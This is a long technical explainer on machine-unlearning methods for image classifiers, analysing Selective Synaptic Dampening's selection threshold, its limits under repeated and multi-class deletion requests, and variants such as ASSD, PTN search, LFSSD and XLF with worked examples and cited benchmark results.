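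Results in *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) fit the limit well. *UnAct* proposes a rival method that weakens the units most active on the forget images, and compares it with SSD tuned over a grid of settings. It measures distance from a retrained model by adding the gap in test accuracy on the retained classes to the gap on the forgotten class, in percentage points.

For single CIFAR-10 classes, where the limit is 10, the best threshold found was α = 8, which gave a distance of 0.3 points. Raising α to 10 with the other settings unchanged increased the distance to 93.5 points, almost the same as the 93.7 for the unedited network. On CIFAR-20, where the limit is 20, SSD worked well with α = 15 but had no useful effect with α = 20.

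Muizz and colleagues also tried removing five classes in a single request, using the thresholds they had chosen for one class. Five classes are 50% of CIFAR-10, 25% of CIFAR-20 and 5% of CIFAR-100, so the limits are 2, 4 and 20, all below the thresholds of 8, 15 and 50. As expected with thresholds above the limits, SSD did not reduce accuracy on the five classes, which stayed at about 93%, 89% and 81%. An owner who processes several deletion requests together therefore needs a lower threshold than for each request alone.

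The limit is exact only if the code squares each example's gradient before averaging. SSD's released code averages gradients over each batch before squaring them, so the ratio can exceed the limit. In the earlier example with batches of 64, this averaging raised the ratio from 2 to 65, far above the limit of 10 for a class that makes up 10% of the data.

This may be why Hatami and colleagues could report complete forgetting of single CIFAR-10 classes with a listed threshold of 25, which the limit would rule out. But they also adjusted their settings for some datasets, so the threshold may have been lower in those runs. Muizz and colleagues also averaged within batches, and it isn't obvious why their results still fall within the limit. Perhaps each of their batches contained only one class. In that case, the full-set score would again be a weighted average that included the forget class's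 score, and the limit would hold.

### Why SSD uses scores from the full training set

SSD is meant to select parameters that matter more to the forget set than to the data the network should keep. Comparing forget-set scores with retain-set scores would test this directly, but the retain set changes with every request, so the owner would have to process nearly all the training data each time. *FiCABU* (2025), a design for a chip that performs unlearning on small devices, gives the same reason for using full-set scores.

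Once the owner has stored the full-set scores and discarded the training set, each request needs only a pass over the examples to be forgotten.

Foster and colleagues argue that this substitution loses little accuracy, because the forget set is usually so small that the two scores are nearly identical. The scores can still differ greatly for highly specialised parameters. If a parameter matters 1,000 times more to a forget set containing 1% of the data than to the retain set, its forget-set score is only about 91 times its full-set score, because the forget set accounts for most of the full-set score. This makes no practical difference, since SSD nearly deletes the parameter in either case.

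The substitution matters more near the threshold, especially for larger forget sets. If $s$ is a parameter's forget-set score divided by its retain-set score, a little algebra shows that SSD selects the parameter only if

$$s > \frac{\alpha(1-f)}{1-\alpha f}$$

Selective Synaptic Dampening selects a parameter when its average importance on the forget set is more than α times its average importance on the full training set. Because the full set includes the forget set, this test becomes stricter as the forget set grows, even if α stays the same. Let $f$ be the forget set's share of the training data, and let $s$ be a parameter's average importance on the forget set divided by its average importance on the remaining data. The parameter is selected when $s > \alpha(1-f)/(1-\alpha f)$, for $\alpha f$ below 1. With α = 10 and a forget set of 1%, $s$ must be above 11, which is close to the intended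 threshold of 10. It must be above 19 for a forget set of 5% and above 91 for one of 9%. At 10%, no value is high enough.

The stored file contains one score for each parameter. At four bytes each, the Vision Transformer's 85 million scores take up 340 megabytes, more than twice the 154 megabytes of the raw CIFAR training images. For a dataset like this, keeping the scores instead of the images saves no disk space, but it has the advantage that the owner no longer has to hold other people's data.

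The owner still needs the forget set and its labels when a request arrives. If the training data is gone, the person making the request has to supply the examples again, and may not have all of them. Muizz and colleagues tested this by giving SSD only some of the images from the class to be removed, along with scores from the full training set. The distance from the retrained model rose from 0.3 points with all 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class to 90 with five images. Choosing the best α for five images only reduced it to 87. With few images, SSD ruined the network for some classes and barely changed it for others.

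Muizz and colleagues trace this to the selection rule. The number of parameters above a fixed threshold depends on scores estimated from the forget images, so a poor estimate can make SSD change far too many or too few. Their method instead selects a fixed percentage of the units in the network's last layers, so the number of images cannot affect how many units it changes.

### How stored scores go out of date

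After the first deletion, the stored scores still come from the original model and still reflect the deleted data. Foster and colleagues expect the influence of the deleted data to be harmless. Suppose the owner removes class A, which is 1% of the data. One parameter scores 100 on class A, which adds 1 to its full-set score, and the rest of the data adds another 1. Its importance ratio is 100/2 = 50, so SSD shrinks it to 2% of its value. Later the owner wants to remove class B, on which the parameter now scores 12. Without class A in the full-set score, the ratio would be about 12, and SSD would shrink the parameter again. With the stored score the ratio is 6, so SSD doesn't shrink it, but so little of the parameter remains that this mistake hardly matters.

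Foster and colleagues describe this false protection as the only consequence of outdated scores, which seems too optimistic. A parameter's gradient depends on the values of the other parameters, so shrinking some of them changes the scores of the rest. The network may rely more on a parameter that SSD left alone. If that parameter's true full-set score has risen from 1 to 3 while the stored score is still 1, a forget-set score of 12 gives a ratio of 12 instead of 4, and SSD shrinks a parameter it should have protected.

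Foster and colleagues hypothesize that such errors would take many requests to build up, because each request changes only a small share of the parameters. They did not test repeated requests. Recomputing the scores would correct both errors, but the owner could do this only if they had kept the data.

Even with up-to-date scores, SSD can handle only a finite number of requests, because it shrinks parameters and never restores them. If two requests each multiply a parameter by 0.08, only 0.64% of its original value remains. Each edit can also harm the network's performance on the retained data, and the damage accumulates. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that repeated forgetting can degrade the model significantly if α and λ are badly chosen. An owner who has discarded the training data cannot repair the network the way UNSIR does, by training on retained examples.

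### Tests of repeated requests

Hatami and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and then removed nine of the ten classes, one after another. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for six of the nine removals.

| Request | Class removed | Retrained model, remaining classes | SSD, remaining classes | SSD, class just removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aeroplanes | 89.2 | 86.4 | 0.0 |
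| 2 | Cars | 88.7 | 70.8 | 42.3 |
| 3 | Birds | 90.1 | 72.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | Deer | 95.0 | 81.0 | 58.3 |
| 7 | Frogs | 97.1 | 70.9 | 98.2 |
| 9 | Ships | 100.0 | 56.0 | 71.4 |

The retrained model improves because it has fewer classes to confuse, and by the end it has only trucks to predict. SSD damaged the network and failed to make it forget. After the seventh request, the network still recognised 98% of the frogs it was supposed to forget, while its accuracy on the remaining classes was 26 points below the retrained model's. The experiment used one network and one order of classes, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

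However, accuracy on classes that SSD had already removed did not recover. The average over all the removed classes implies that accuracy on each one stayed roughly where its own removal request had left it. Random relabelling had the opposite problem. It reduced accuracy on every newly removed class to zero, but accuracy on the earlier ones rose again. By the ninth request, the network correctly classified 78% of the pictures from the nine removed classes, compared with 54% for SSD.

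Muizz and colleagues made five forgetting requests in a row on a ResNet18, with five different class orders for each dataset. Accuracy on the remaining classes hardly changed on any of the three datasets. But on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on the classes SSD was supposed to have removed rose from zero after the first request to 47.7%, 63.3%, 71.0% and 76.1% after the next four. Outdated scores cannot be the cause, because the researchers recomputed SSD's scores before every request.

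Those averages almost exactly match the 47.5%, 63.3%, 71.3% and 76.0% that would result if the first class stayed at zero and all the later ones stayed at 95%, so the later requests apparently did nothing. The same averages could arise if each new deletion restored all the earlier classes, but that is unlikely for a method that only shrinks weights, and it did not happen in Hatami and colleagues' test. On CIFAR-20 the failure was less complete, with an average of 62% after five requests. On CIFAR-100, SSD kept working, with an average of only 0.5% after five requests and accuracy on the remaining classes still about 77%.

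Muizz and colleagues do not explain the difference between the datasets, but the $1/f$ limit may account for part of it. Each deletion leaves fewer classes, so the next class deleted makes up a larger share of the remaining data. If the recomputed scores covered only the remaining classes, the limit on CIFAR-10 would fall from 10 to 9 at the second request and to the threshold of 8 at the third. On CIFAR-20 it would fall from 20 to 16 by the fifth request, just above the threshold of 15. On CIFAR-100 it would fall only from 100 to 96, far above the threshold of 50. If this is the cause, an owner who expects a series of requests has to lower α as classes are deleted, even if the first deletion worked perfectly.

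## Setting the threshold

At the usual settings, SSD shrinks every parameter it selects almost to zero, so the result depends mostly on the selection threshold α. If α is too low, accuracy falls on all data, and if it is too high, the network still recognises the forget set. A range of values in between usually works, but that range varies by task. The surest way to find it is to compare the edited network with one retrained without the forget set, but SSD is meant to avoid that retraining.

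### The original search

Foster and colleagues tuned α and λ with Optuna, a program that proposes new values close to those that have worked well so far. They did 50 runs and used only two forget sets: rockets and "vehicles 2", the CIFAR-20 superclass that contains them. For ResNet18 they used α = 10 and λ = 1 on every CIFAR task. For the Vision Transformer they kept λ at 1 but lowered α to 5 for whole classes and raised it to 25 for subclasses. For faces, which resemble one another far more than CIFAR classes such as rockets and mushrooms do, they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1.

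"Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening" acknowledges that finding good values for α and λ is a practical limitation, but notes that α stayed between 5 and 50 and λ between 0.1 and 1 across two very different networks. These tenfold ranges offer little reassurance, because the method often doesn't tolerate errors of that size.

The search can also take longer than retraining. One run of SSD on ResNet18 took about 120 seconds, including loading the network and measuring the result. Fifty such runs would take 100 minutes, while retraining the CIFAR-100 network took 30 minutes. A sensible implementation would be much faster, because the importance scores do not depend on α or λ. The owner can compute them once, then only edit the network and measure the result for each trial.

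### A plateau that moves

Schoepf and colleagues describe the good values of α as a plateau. When α is below this range, SSD destroys the network's accuracy, and the membership attack score is low only because the network has lost nearly everything it learned. When α is above the range, accuracy is fine, but the attack score rises towards that of the unedited network.

When rockets are a CIFAR-100 class, retain accuracy levels off at about α = 10 and the attack score starts to rise at about 80, with a plateau in between. When the same 500 images are forgotten as a CIFAR-20 subclass, the plateau runs only from 5 to 25. This is probably because CIFAR-100 has an output just for rockets, and the weights leading to it matter mainly for classifying rockets. In CIFAR-20 the corresponding output also covers tanks, tractors and other vehicles, so fewer parameters have a very high importance ratio.

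The published setting for ResNet18, α = 10, is at the lower edge of the CIFAR-100 plateau for rockets. It would be too low for a class whose plateau starts slightly higher, and this seems to be what happened with "baby". Removing that class with α = 10 cut ResNet18's retain accuracy from 76.38% to 44.05%. (Schoepf and colleagues do not specify whether they scored training or test images, but 76% is typical of test accuracy on CIFAR-100.) The measures of forgetting did not reveal this damage, since forget accuracy was zero and the attack score was 5.4%, against 2.4% for a retrained model.

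A higher threshold might have prevented this. Muizz and colleagues tuned on five other classes and chose α = 50 for CIFAR-100, which is well inside the rocket plateau. They report that their settings also worked on three more classes for which the original SSD paper reported failures. Their networks and code were different, so the threshold may not fully explain the better results.

A fixed α can also be too high. After SSD, the Vision Transformer still correctly classified 37% of the lamps in CIFAR-100 and 54% of the household electrical devices in CIFAR-20, whereas a retrained model would get none of them right. The attack scores, 0.4% and 1.3%, nevertheless suggested complete forgetting.

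The same setting can forget too much when removing one class and too little when removing another. Muizz and colleagues searched a grid of α and λ for a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10. With the best combination, removing one class reduced test accuracy on the other nine to 9.6%, about what guessing would achieve, while trying to remove another class left the network's accuracy on that class largely intact.

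Other researchers who tuned SSD ended up with equally scattered values:

- *The Unseen Threat* (2026) uses α = 10 for CIFAR-10 and α = 100 for a smaller five-class dataset.
- *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification* (2024) needed a different α for different classes of one text classifier, which predicts ratings from 1 to 5. The values were 14, 2, 2, 2 and 6.
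- *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) tuned α and λ separately for three training seeds. In one test the chosen pairs were (10, 0.1), (1, 0.5) and (10, 5).

The text classifier's thresholds are low, as expected from the $1/f$ limit. With five classes, the limit for an average class is 5, so a threshold of 14 can work only if the class is rare or the code averages gradients before squaring them.

The variation between seeds is harder to interpret. If several settings perform about equally well, small random differences can decide which one comes out best. But the three best pairs are not close to one another. A selected parameter keeps less than 1% of its value with the first pair and can keep up to half with the other two.

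### ASSD: choosing α from the size of the forget set

Schoepf and colleagues designed adaptive selective synaptic dampening (ASSD) to remove the search altogether. It fixes how many parameters to change and lets α follow from that. The method rests on three assumptions:

1. λ can stay at 1, because α matters far more.
2. The sizes of classes, and of the groups of similar examples within them, follow a power law, with a few large groups and a long tail of small ones.
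3. Similar examples share parameters, so the number of parameters to change grows more slowly than the number of examples to forget.

From the last two they arrive at a formula for a percentile:

$$p = 100 - \log\!\left(1 + 100\,\frac{|D_f|}{|D|}\right)$$

ASSD ranks all the parameters by importance ratio and sets α to the ratio at percentile $p$. It then runs SSD as usual, shrinking the parameters whose ratios exceed α. If $p$ is 99, for example, it shrinks the top 1%.

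The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm. The table gives $p$ for two common bases and roughly how many parameters ASSD would change in an 11-million-parameter ResNet18.

| Forget share | p, natural log | Parameters changed | p, base 10 | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.31 | 76,000 | 99.70 | 33,000 |
| 5% | 98.21 | 197,000 | 99.22 | 86,000 |
| 10% | 97.60 | 264,000 | 98.96 | 115,000 |

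ASSD changes 2.3 times as many parameters with the natural logarithm as with base 10. With either base, it changes only about 3.5 times as many parameters when there is ten times as much data to forget. Foster and colleagues changed 1.7% of the parameters to make a network forget the rockets in CIFAR-100. For a forget set of that size, ASSD would change 0.7% with the natural logarithm and 0.3% with base 10.

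The printed formula for α has a more serious problem. It takes the percentile of $F_i(D)/F_i(D_f)$, the inverse of the importance ratio. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters and $p$ is 99. Ten parameters have importance ratios above 40, most of the rest are near 1, and the ten lowest are below 0.05. The intended rule would set α to about 40 and shrink the top ten parameters. Inverting the ratios makes the ten lowest the ten highest, all above 20, so the printed rule would set α to about 20. The parameters that matter least to the forget set would then determine the threshold, and $p$ would no longer control how many parameters are above it.

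The paper's text describes selecting the most specialised parameters, so the inversion is probably a misprint. Anyone implementing ASSD should check the direction of the ratio and the base of the logarithm in the released code.

The formula is best regarded as a rule of thumb. A power law does not imply a logarithm, and the 100 in the formula appears only because the forget share is a percentage. The CIFAR datasets also have equally sized classes by design, so the second assumption can hold only for groups within classes. Schoepf and colleagues say a theoretical guarantee is practically out of reach and offer their experiments as justification.

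The percentile has an advantage over a fixed α. SSD changes nothing when its threshold is above the $1/f$ limit, whereas ASSD always selects some parameters because some always rank highest. The limit still restricts how much ASSD can shrink them. If the forget set is half the data, no importance ratio can exceed 2, so with λ fixed at 1 no parameter can lose more than half its value. λ would then matter a great deal, but the search behind the first assumption used only the rocket class, which is 1% of CIFAR-100.

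### How well ASSD chooses

ASSD works as intended when forgetting whole classes. After it removed "baby" from the CIFAR-100 ResNet18, retain accuracy was 76.10%, compared with 44.05% for SSD and 76.38% before the edit. On the Vision Transformer, ASSD reduced accuracy on the lamps and the electrical devices to zero, whereas after SSD the model still classified many of them correctly.

The drawback is that ASSD kept slightly less accuracy than SSD on most of the other classes, as one would expect because SSD was tuned on these benchmarks. The largest gap on ResNet18 was for the natural scenes in CIFAR-20, where ASSD reduced retain accuracy from 82.1% to 79.3% and SSD didn't reduce it.

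For subclasses, however, the right forget accuracy is often far from zero. The table shows the percentage of forgotten pictures that each network still put in the correct superclass.

| Subclass of CIFAR-20 | Network | Unedited | Retrained | SSD | ASSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | ResNet18 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Sea | ResNet18 | 96.3 | 91.5 | 75.4 | 34.2 |
| Lamp | ResNet18 | 72.7 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
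| Baby | Vision Transformer | 96.4 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 40.7 |
| Sea | Vision Transformer | 99.2 | 95.1 | 97.1 | 84.8 |
| Lamp | Vision Transformer | 89.6 | 34.6 | 14.6 | 3.6 |

A retrained ResNet18 still classifies 80% of the babies as people, but after ASSD the network classified none of them that way. That is severe over-forgetting, and at 8.9% SSD is hardly better. The gap between the methods is wider on the Vision Transformer, where SSD finished within a point of the retrained model and ASSD more than 50 points below it. (SSD barely changed the network in that case, which happened to be close to the right answer.)

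Schoepf and colleagues describe the results for sea pictures as stronger unlearning. ASSD does unlearn more strongly than SSD, but its results are further from the retrained model's. On ResNet18, its forget accuracy is 57 points below the retrained model's, compared with 16 points for SSD. The attack scores follow the same pattern, at 52% for the retrained model, 22% for SSD and 3% for ASSD.

The formula makes this kind of error hard to avoid. "Baby" is 500 of 50,000 training images whether it is a class of its own or part of "people", so $p$ is the same in both tasks, though α can differ because the importance ratios do. The two tasks differ in how well a retrained network would do on the forgotten pictures, but the rule doesn't take this into account. ASSD uses only the number of forgotten pictures and the ranking of the parameters. Foster and colleagues had suggested estimating the settings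 from the losses on the forget set, which would use some information about the pictures themselves.

When the forget set was 100 random CIFAR-10 images, ASSD barely changed ResNet18's retain accuracy, from 90.71% to 90.67%. SSD averaged 88.68% and varied much more between runs. But ASSD also left forget accuracy unchanged at 95.30% and moved the attack score by no more than a quarter of a point. The retrained model is so similar to the unedited network on these measures that they can't show whether ASSD removed anything.

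### PTN search: loosening the threshold until the known examples go

ASSD's formula requires the size of the forget set, which is sometimes unknown. For example, an attacker may have planted 1,000 poisoned images among 50,000, each with a small visual pattern and a false label, so that the network learns to give that label to any image with the pattern. If the owner has found only 100 of them, the forget share used in the formula is 0.2% instead of 2%. With the natural logarithm, ASSD would then change 0.18% of the parameters instead of 1.1%.

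Poison Trigger Neutralisation (PTN) search is a way to set the threshold in this situation. It uses the known bad examples as a gauge:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the known bad examples, counting their false labels as correct. Suppose it is 98%.
2. Start with a strict threshold, so that the edit changes very few parameters.
3. Apply the edit to the original network and measure the accuracy on those examples again.
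4. If it is still above a set share of the starting value, loosen the threshold and try again.
5. Stop at the first threshold that brings it down to that share.

The designers set the share at 20%, so in this example the search would stop once accuracy fell to 19.6% or less. If accuracy were 95% at α = 50, 60% at α = 25 and 15% at α = 12, the search would stop at α = 12. Each trial starts from the original network, so many trials can run at the same time.

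PTN search starts with α above the plateau and lowers it, stopping soon after forgetting begins. It should therefore end near the plateau's upper edge, far from the low values that wreck the network. The original setting of α = 10 was near the lower edge for rockets.

PTN search does not measure accuracy on the rest of the training data, because that data still contains the undetected poisoned images with their false labels. An owner who chose α to preserve accuracy on it would partly favor values that leave the attacker's rule in the network.

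The 20% target makes sense for poisoned images, because the model should stop giving them the false label, but it would be too low for most ordinary deletion requests. For example, a ResNet18 retrained without 100 random CIFAR-10 images still classifies 94% of them correctly, so cutting accuracy to a fifth of its starting value would cause severe over-forgetting.

The search also depends on how informative the known examples are. With 100 examples, a measured accuracy of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With ten, each example changes the measured accuracy by 10 points. More fundamentally, a search over α cannot repair bad importance scores, as Muizz and colleagues found when they gave SSD only five images of a class. Poisoned images may be an easier case than whole classes, which are more varied, because poisoned images share one pattern and a few of them could be enough to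 reveal the parameters that respond to it.

### Newer rules

Two papers from 2025 and 2026 offer other ways to decide how far the edit should go. *FiCABU* starts from the observation that most of the parameters SSD selects are in the later layers, close to the output, where networks tend to store detail about particular classes. Earlier layers detect edges, textures and other features that every class needs. It therefore makes α depend on a layer's position, multiplying both α and λ by

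$$S(l) = 1 + 9\,\frac{\sigma(l)-\sigma(1)}{\sigma(L)-\sigma(1)}, \qquad \sigma(l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(l-c)}}$$

Here $l$ numbers the layers backwards from the output, $L$ is the first layer of the network, and $c$ is the position where the curve rises most steeply. The multiplier is 1 at the output and 10 at the input. With α = 10, a parameter with a ratio of 50 would shrink to 2% of its value in the last layer, but the threshold in the first layer is 100, so the parameter would stay unchanged there. To place $c$, the designers first run ordinary SSD and see which layers it changes most, so the rule still needs some tuning.

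The depth rule had a small benefit. Averaged over most of the CIFAR-20 classes tested, SSD reduced ResNet18's accuracy on the retained training images from 96.95% to 92.28%, and the depth rule raised that to 92.58%. The Vision Transformer gained 0.4 percentage points, but its accuracy on the data to be forgotten also rose, from 1.3% to 2.7%, so a weaker edit may explain some of the gain.

A second idea in *FiCABU* worked better. The method edits one layer at a time, starting at the output, and at set points checks accuracy on a batch of 64 images from the forget set. It stops once accuracy falls to random guessing (5% for CIFAR-20), leaving the earlier layers unchanged. With α still at 10, this raised ResNet18's average retain accuracy to 93.07% and cut computation by 87.5%. On a hardware prototype that stores parameters as 8-bit numbers, the two ideas together gave 93.08%, compared with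 88.87% for SSD.

These averages cover only classes on which ordinary SSD had already reached random guessing, so they do not show whether either idea would help where the original threshold fails to remove a class. Random guessing is also too low a target for many subclasses, for the same reason as PTN's 20%.

Muizz and colleagues use a simpler rule for choosing settings without a retrained model. They try a grid of settings, discard any that leave forget accuracy above zero, and keep the one with the highest retain accuracy. They compared this rule with choosing the setting that produced the model closest to a retrained one, for three unlearning methods on three datasets. Both picked the same setting in eight of nine cases.

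This works because Muizz and colleagues removed whole classes, for which a retrained model's forget accuracy is known in advance to be zero. The owner needs some labelled pictures of the other classes to measure retain accuracy, but these don't have to be training data. Muizz and colleagues chose and evaluated their settings on the same test images, so the reported results are probably a little optimistic. For the babies in CIFAR-20, the retrained model's forget accuracy is 80%, and the rule would discard every setting that came close to it.

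## Scoring parameters without labels

SSD computes its Fisher scores from the loss, so the owner needs a label for every image in the forget set. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) removes this requirement. Its method, loss-free SSD (LFSSD), replaces only the score and keeps SSD's rules for selecting and shrinking parameters.

### Measuring the output instead of the loss

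The new score comes from continual learning. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, measured how far a network's output moves when one parameter moves slightly. A CIFAR-100 classifier has 100 outputs, and computing a separate gradient for each would take 100 backward passes per image. They therefore used the squared length of the output, which is the sum of the squares of all the outputs and needs only one pass. If $f(x)$ is the list of outputs for image $x$, the score is

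$$\Omega_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\frac{\partial\, \lVert f(x)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

They squared the length to simplify the mathematics, a choice that a later version of the method reverses.

Foster and colleagues suggest two uses for a label-free method. The first is forgetting data from a network that learned partly from its own guessed labels, which may be wrong. The second is removing a catalogue of copyrighted images as a precaution, when the owner doesn't know whether the network trained on them. If the network never trained on an image, it should be left unchanged, but LFSSD will still shrink any parameters that respond unusually strongly to that image.

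Ignoring labels also discards information. A picture of a rocket contributes the same amount to the score whether its training label was "rocket" or "mushroom".

### The two scores on the same pictures

The three invented pictures from the Fisher calculation show how the scores differ. The weight again connects a feature of strength $h$ to the "rocket" output, $z$. Suppose the network's only other output is always 0, and both outputs are raw class scores, before the network converts them to probabilities. The squared length of the output vector is then $z^2$, and its gradient with respect to the weight is $2zh$.

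| Picture | Probability of "rocket" | $h$ | $z$ | Fisher contribution | LFSSD contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rocket | 0.9 | 2 | 2.20 | 0.04 | 8.8 |
| Blurry rocket | 0.6 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | 1 | −2.20 | 0.01 | 4.4 |
| Average (the score) | | | | 0.07 | 4.7 |

The overall sizes of the scores don't matter, because SSD and LFSSD use only ratios. The blurry rocket accounts for 76% of the Fisher score but 6% of the LFSSD score, which gives more weight to pictures with large outputs. If the two rockets are the forget set, the weight's importance ratio is 1.4 with the Fisher score and 1.03 with the LFSSD score.

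Aljundi and colleagues present their score as a way to avoid vanishing gradients, since a network still has an output when it fits an image perfectly. This holds for raw class scores, but if the outputs are probabilities, raising the clear rocket's probability from 0.9 to 0.999 still shrinks its contribution about 70-fold. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, notes that the description in *Memory Aware Synapses* suggests probabilities, while its code seems to use raw scores. Foster and colleagues refer only to the network's "output".

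The length of the output also doesn't fully reflect the network's prediction. Suppose both outputs are 3, so the two classes are equally probable. A parameter that raises one output and lowers the other, each at a rate of 1, affects which class the network predicts. The square of its loss gradient is 1, but its LFSSD contribution is zero because the two changes cancel in the length. A parameter that raises both outputs at a rate of 1 doesn't change the probabilities, so its Fisher contribution is zero, but its LFSSD contribution is 12.

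### Why the same threshold is stricter

Although they can differ, the output-sensitivity score and the Fisher score are closely related. Benzing argues that when a network is confident, the top class dominates the squared length of the probability vector, so the output-sensitivity score becomes roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of the loss. If the gradients follow a bell curve centred near zero, that average is about 0.8 times the square root of the Fisher score, which is the average squared gradient. In Benzing's tests, the correlation between the output-sensitivity score and the square root of the Fisher score was about 0.9 on a digit-recognition benchmark and close to 1 on CIFAR.

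This suggests that a given α is a stricter test in LFSSD than in SSD. Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data, and a parameter's gradients have one constant size on the forget set and a smaller constant size elsewhere. The importance ratios would be:

| Gradient size on forget set, relative to other data | Ratio with squared gradients (SSD) | Ratio with absolute gradients (LFSSD) |
|---|---|---|
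| 3 times | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 times | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 times | 50.3 | 9.2 |
| 30 times | 90.1 | 23.3 |
| 100 times | 99.0 | 50.3 |

With α = 10, SSD would select the parameter if its gradients were more than 3.3 times larger on the forget set, while LFSSD would select it only if they were more than 11 times larger. The square-root relation does not hold for highly specialised parameters, because both ratios have the same upper limit, $1/f$.

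Foster and colleagues' settings fit this pattern. For LFSSD, they lowered α from 10 to 5 for CIFAR-20 classes, from 25 to 10 for subclasses on the Vision Transformer, and from 50 to 10 for faces. When they removed the rocket class from CIFAR-100, α = 25 worked well, but α = 50 left forget accuracy at 72%. With SSD, the attack score for the same class began to rise only at about α = 80.

### Results against SSD

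LFSSD did well on whole classes. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet18, both SSD and LFSSD reduced forget accuracy to zero for lamps, mushrooms, rockets and sea pictures. SSD lowered retain accuracy by 0.3, 0.7, 1.7 and 2.7 percentage points respectively, and LFSSD by 0.0, 0.0, 0.6 and 0.8. But both used α = 10, so LFSSD may have done less damage because its edit was milder.

The Vision Transformer results are better evidence that the new score selects different parameters. The network still classified 37% of the lamps correctly after SSD, but LFSSD reduced this to zero without lowering retain accuracy. If LFSSD were only stricter than SSD about which parameters to dampen, it would have forgotten fewer lamps.

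LFSSD was less successful with subclasses. The table shows the percentage of forgotten pictures that ResNet18 still put in the correct CIFAR-20 superclass.

| Subclass | Retrained | SSD | LFSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 80.0 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| Sea | 91.5 | 75.4 | 18.1 |
| Lamp | 23.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| Mushroom | 10.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rocket | 10.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

LFSSD came closer than SSD to the retrained model only for lamps. It over-forgot sea pictures badly, and on the Vision Transformer their attack score fell to 6.6%, compared with 66% for the retrained model and 82% for SSD. Foster and colleagues describe LFSSD as competitive with SSD, which is fair for whole classes. Removing the labels did not solve over-forgetting, and the owner still has to choose α.

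### A conflicting description

Lanyon and colleagues describe LFSSD differently. According to their appendix, it divides each parameter's importance ratio by the largest in the same layer, so that layers with large gradients don't dominate the selection. They found LFSSD more stable than SSD across training seeds.

The division is almost certainly a mistake in the write-up. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* gives the formula without it, as does a later paper by the same three researchers. With the division, no ratio could exceed 1, so LFSSD would never change a parameter at the published thresholds of α = 5 and α = 10. Lanyon and colleagues list those same thresholds for their experiments and built on the released code, so the error probably did not affect their results.

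### XLF and scores close to zero

The later paper, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, also introduced PTN search. It proposes that SSD and LFSSD do much of their damage by shrinking parameters whose full-set score is wrongly close to zero. That score is the denominator of the importance ratio, so a small error in it can make an ordinary parameter look highly specialised:

| Parameter | True score on either set | Measured forget-set score | Measured full-set score | Importance ratio |
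|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.005 | 0.991 | 1.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 15 |

The errors are the same size for both parameters, and neither parameter is specialised. With α = 10 and λ = 1, the method leaves A unchanged but shrinks B to 7% of its original value.

Shrinking B does little harm if the network hardly uses it. Shrinking a parameter does more damage when the parameter matters but its score doesn't reflect that, as with the one that selected between two equal outputs. The batch averaging in the released code can also hide a parameter's importance.

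XLF, the version of the method in *Potion*, uses the length of the output without squaring it:

$$\Omega_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\frac{\partial\, \lVert f(x)\rVert}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

The chain rule shows what this changes:

$$\frac{\partial\, \lVert f\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i} = 2\,\lVert f\rVert\,\frac{\partial\, \lVert f\rVert}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Each image's contribution to an LFSSD score is its XLF contribution multiplied by twice the length of the image's output. Suppose two parameters each change the length at a rate of 0.1, one on images with outputs of length 2 and the other on images with outputs of length 20. XLF scores both at 0.1, but LFSSD scores them at 0.4 and 4. Squaring the length therefore spreads the scores out, leaving some much closer to zero than others. For the three pictures above, the XLF contributions are 2, 1 and 1, a much narrower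 range than the LFSSD contributions of 8.8, 0.8 and 4.4.

Schoepf and colleagues illustrate the effect with randomly generated outputs. Squaring the length of the outputs gave the scores heavier tails. Cubing the length made the tails heavier still, and so did taking its square root, which gives extra weight to short outputs. Only the plain length avoids weighting images by the size of their outputs.

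This toy example shows that squaring spreads the scores, but not that it makes the method select the wrong parameters. If the forget images and the other images have outputs of similar length, the extra factor from squaring largely cancels in the importance ratio. But if the forget images' outputs are twice as long as average, squaring roughly doubles the ratio of every parameter that changes the length at the same rate on both sets. In tests on poisoned networks, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points with XLF, compared with 2.6 with LFSSD. XLF's advantage mostly disappeared on a larger network.

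### Other ways to select and edit parameters

Some methods guard against near-zero scores directly. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* includes one that estimates where each parameter would have ended up without a particular record. It takes the record's gradient, subtracts the average gradient, and divides the result by the number of other records times the parameter's average squared gradient plus 0.01. The 0.01 prevents a near-zero score from producing a very large edit. The method then adds the result to the parameter, which can grow as well as shrink.

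*Learning with Unlearning* scores every weight on the data to keep and on the data to delete, then scales each score by dividing it by a cutoff chosen from the ranking of all the weights. It edits a weight as "pure forget" only if the forget score is above its cutoff and the scaled forget score is clearly larger than the scaled retain score. The first condition excludes weights with tiny scores on both sets, which a ratio alone might select by mistake.

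The method replaces the selected weights with fresh random values, which frees them to learn something new. It also edits weights that both the forget set and the retained data need, whereas SSD leaves these unchanged. It moves these shared weights in steps that raise the loss on the forget set, after removing the part of each step that would change the loss on the retained data. If the forget gradient is (3, 1) and the retain gradient is (1, 0), the step goes in the direction (0, 1). A round of training on retained examples then repairs the network, so the owner has to keep some of the data.

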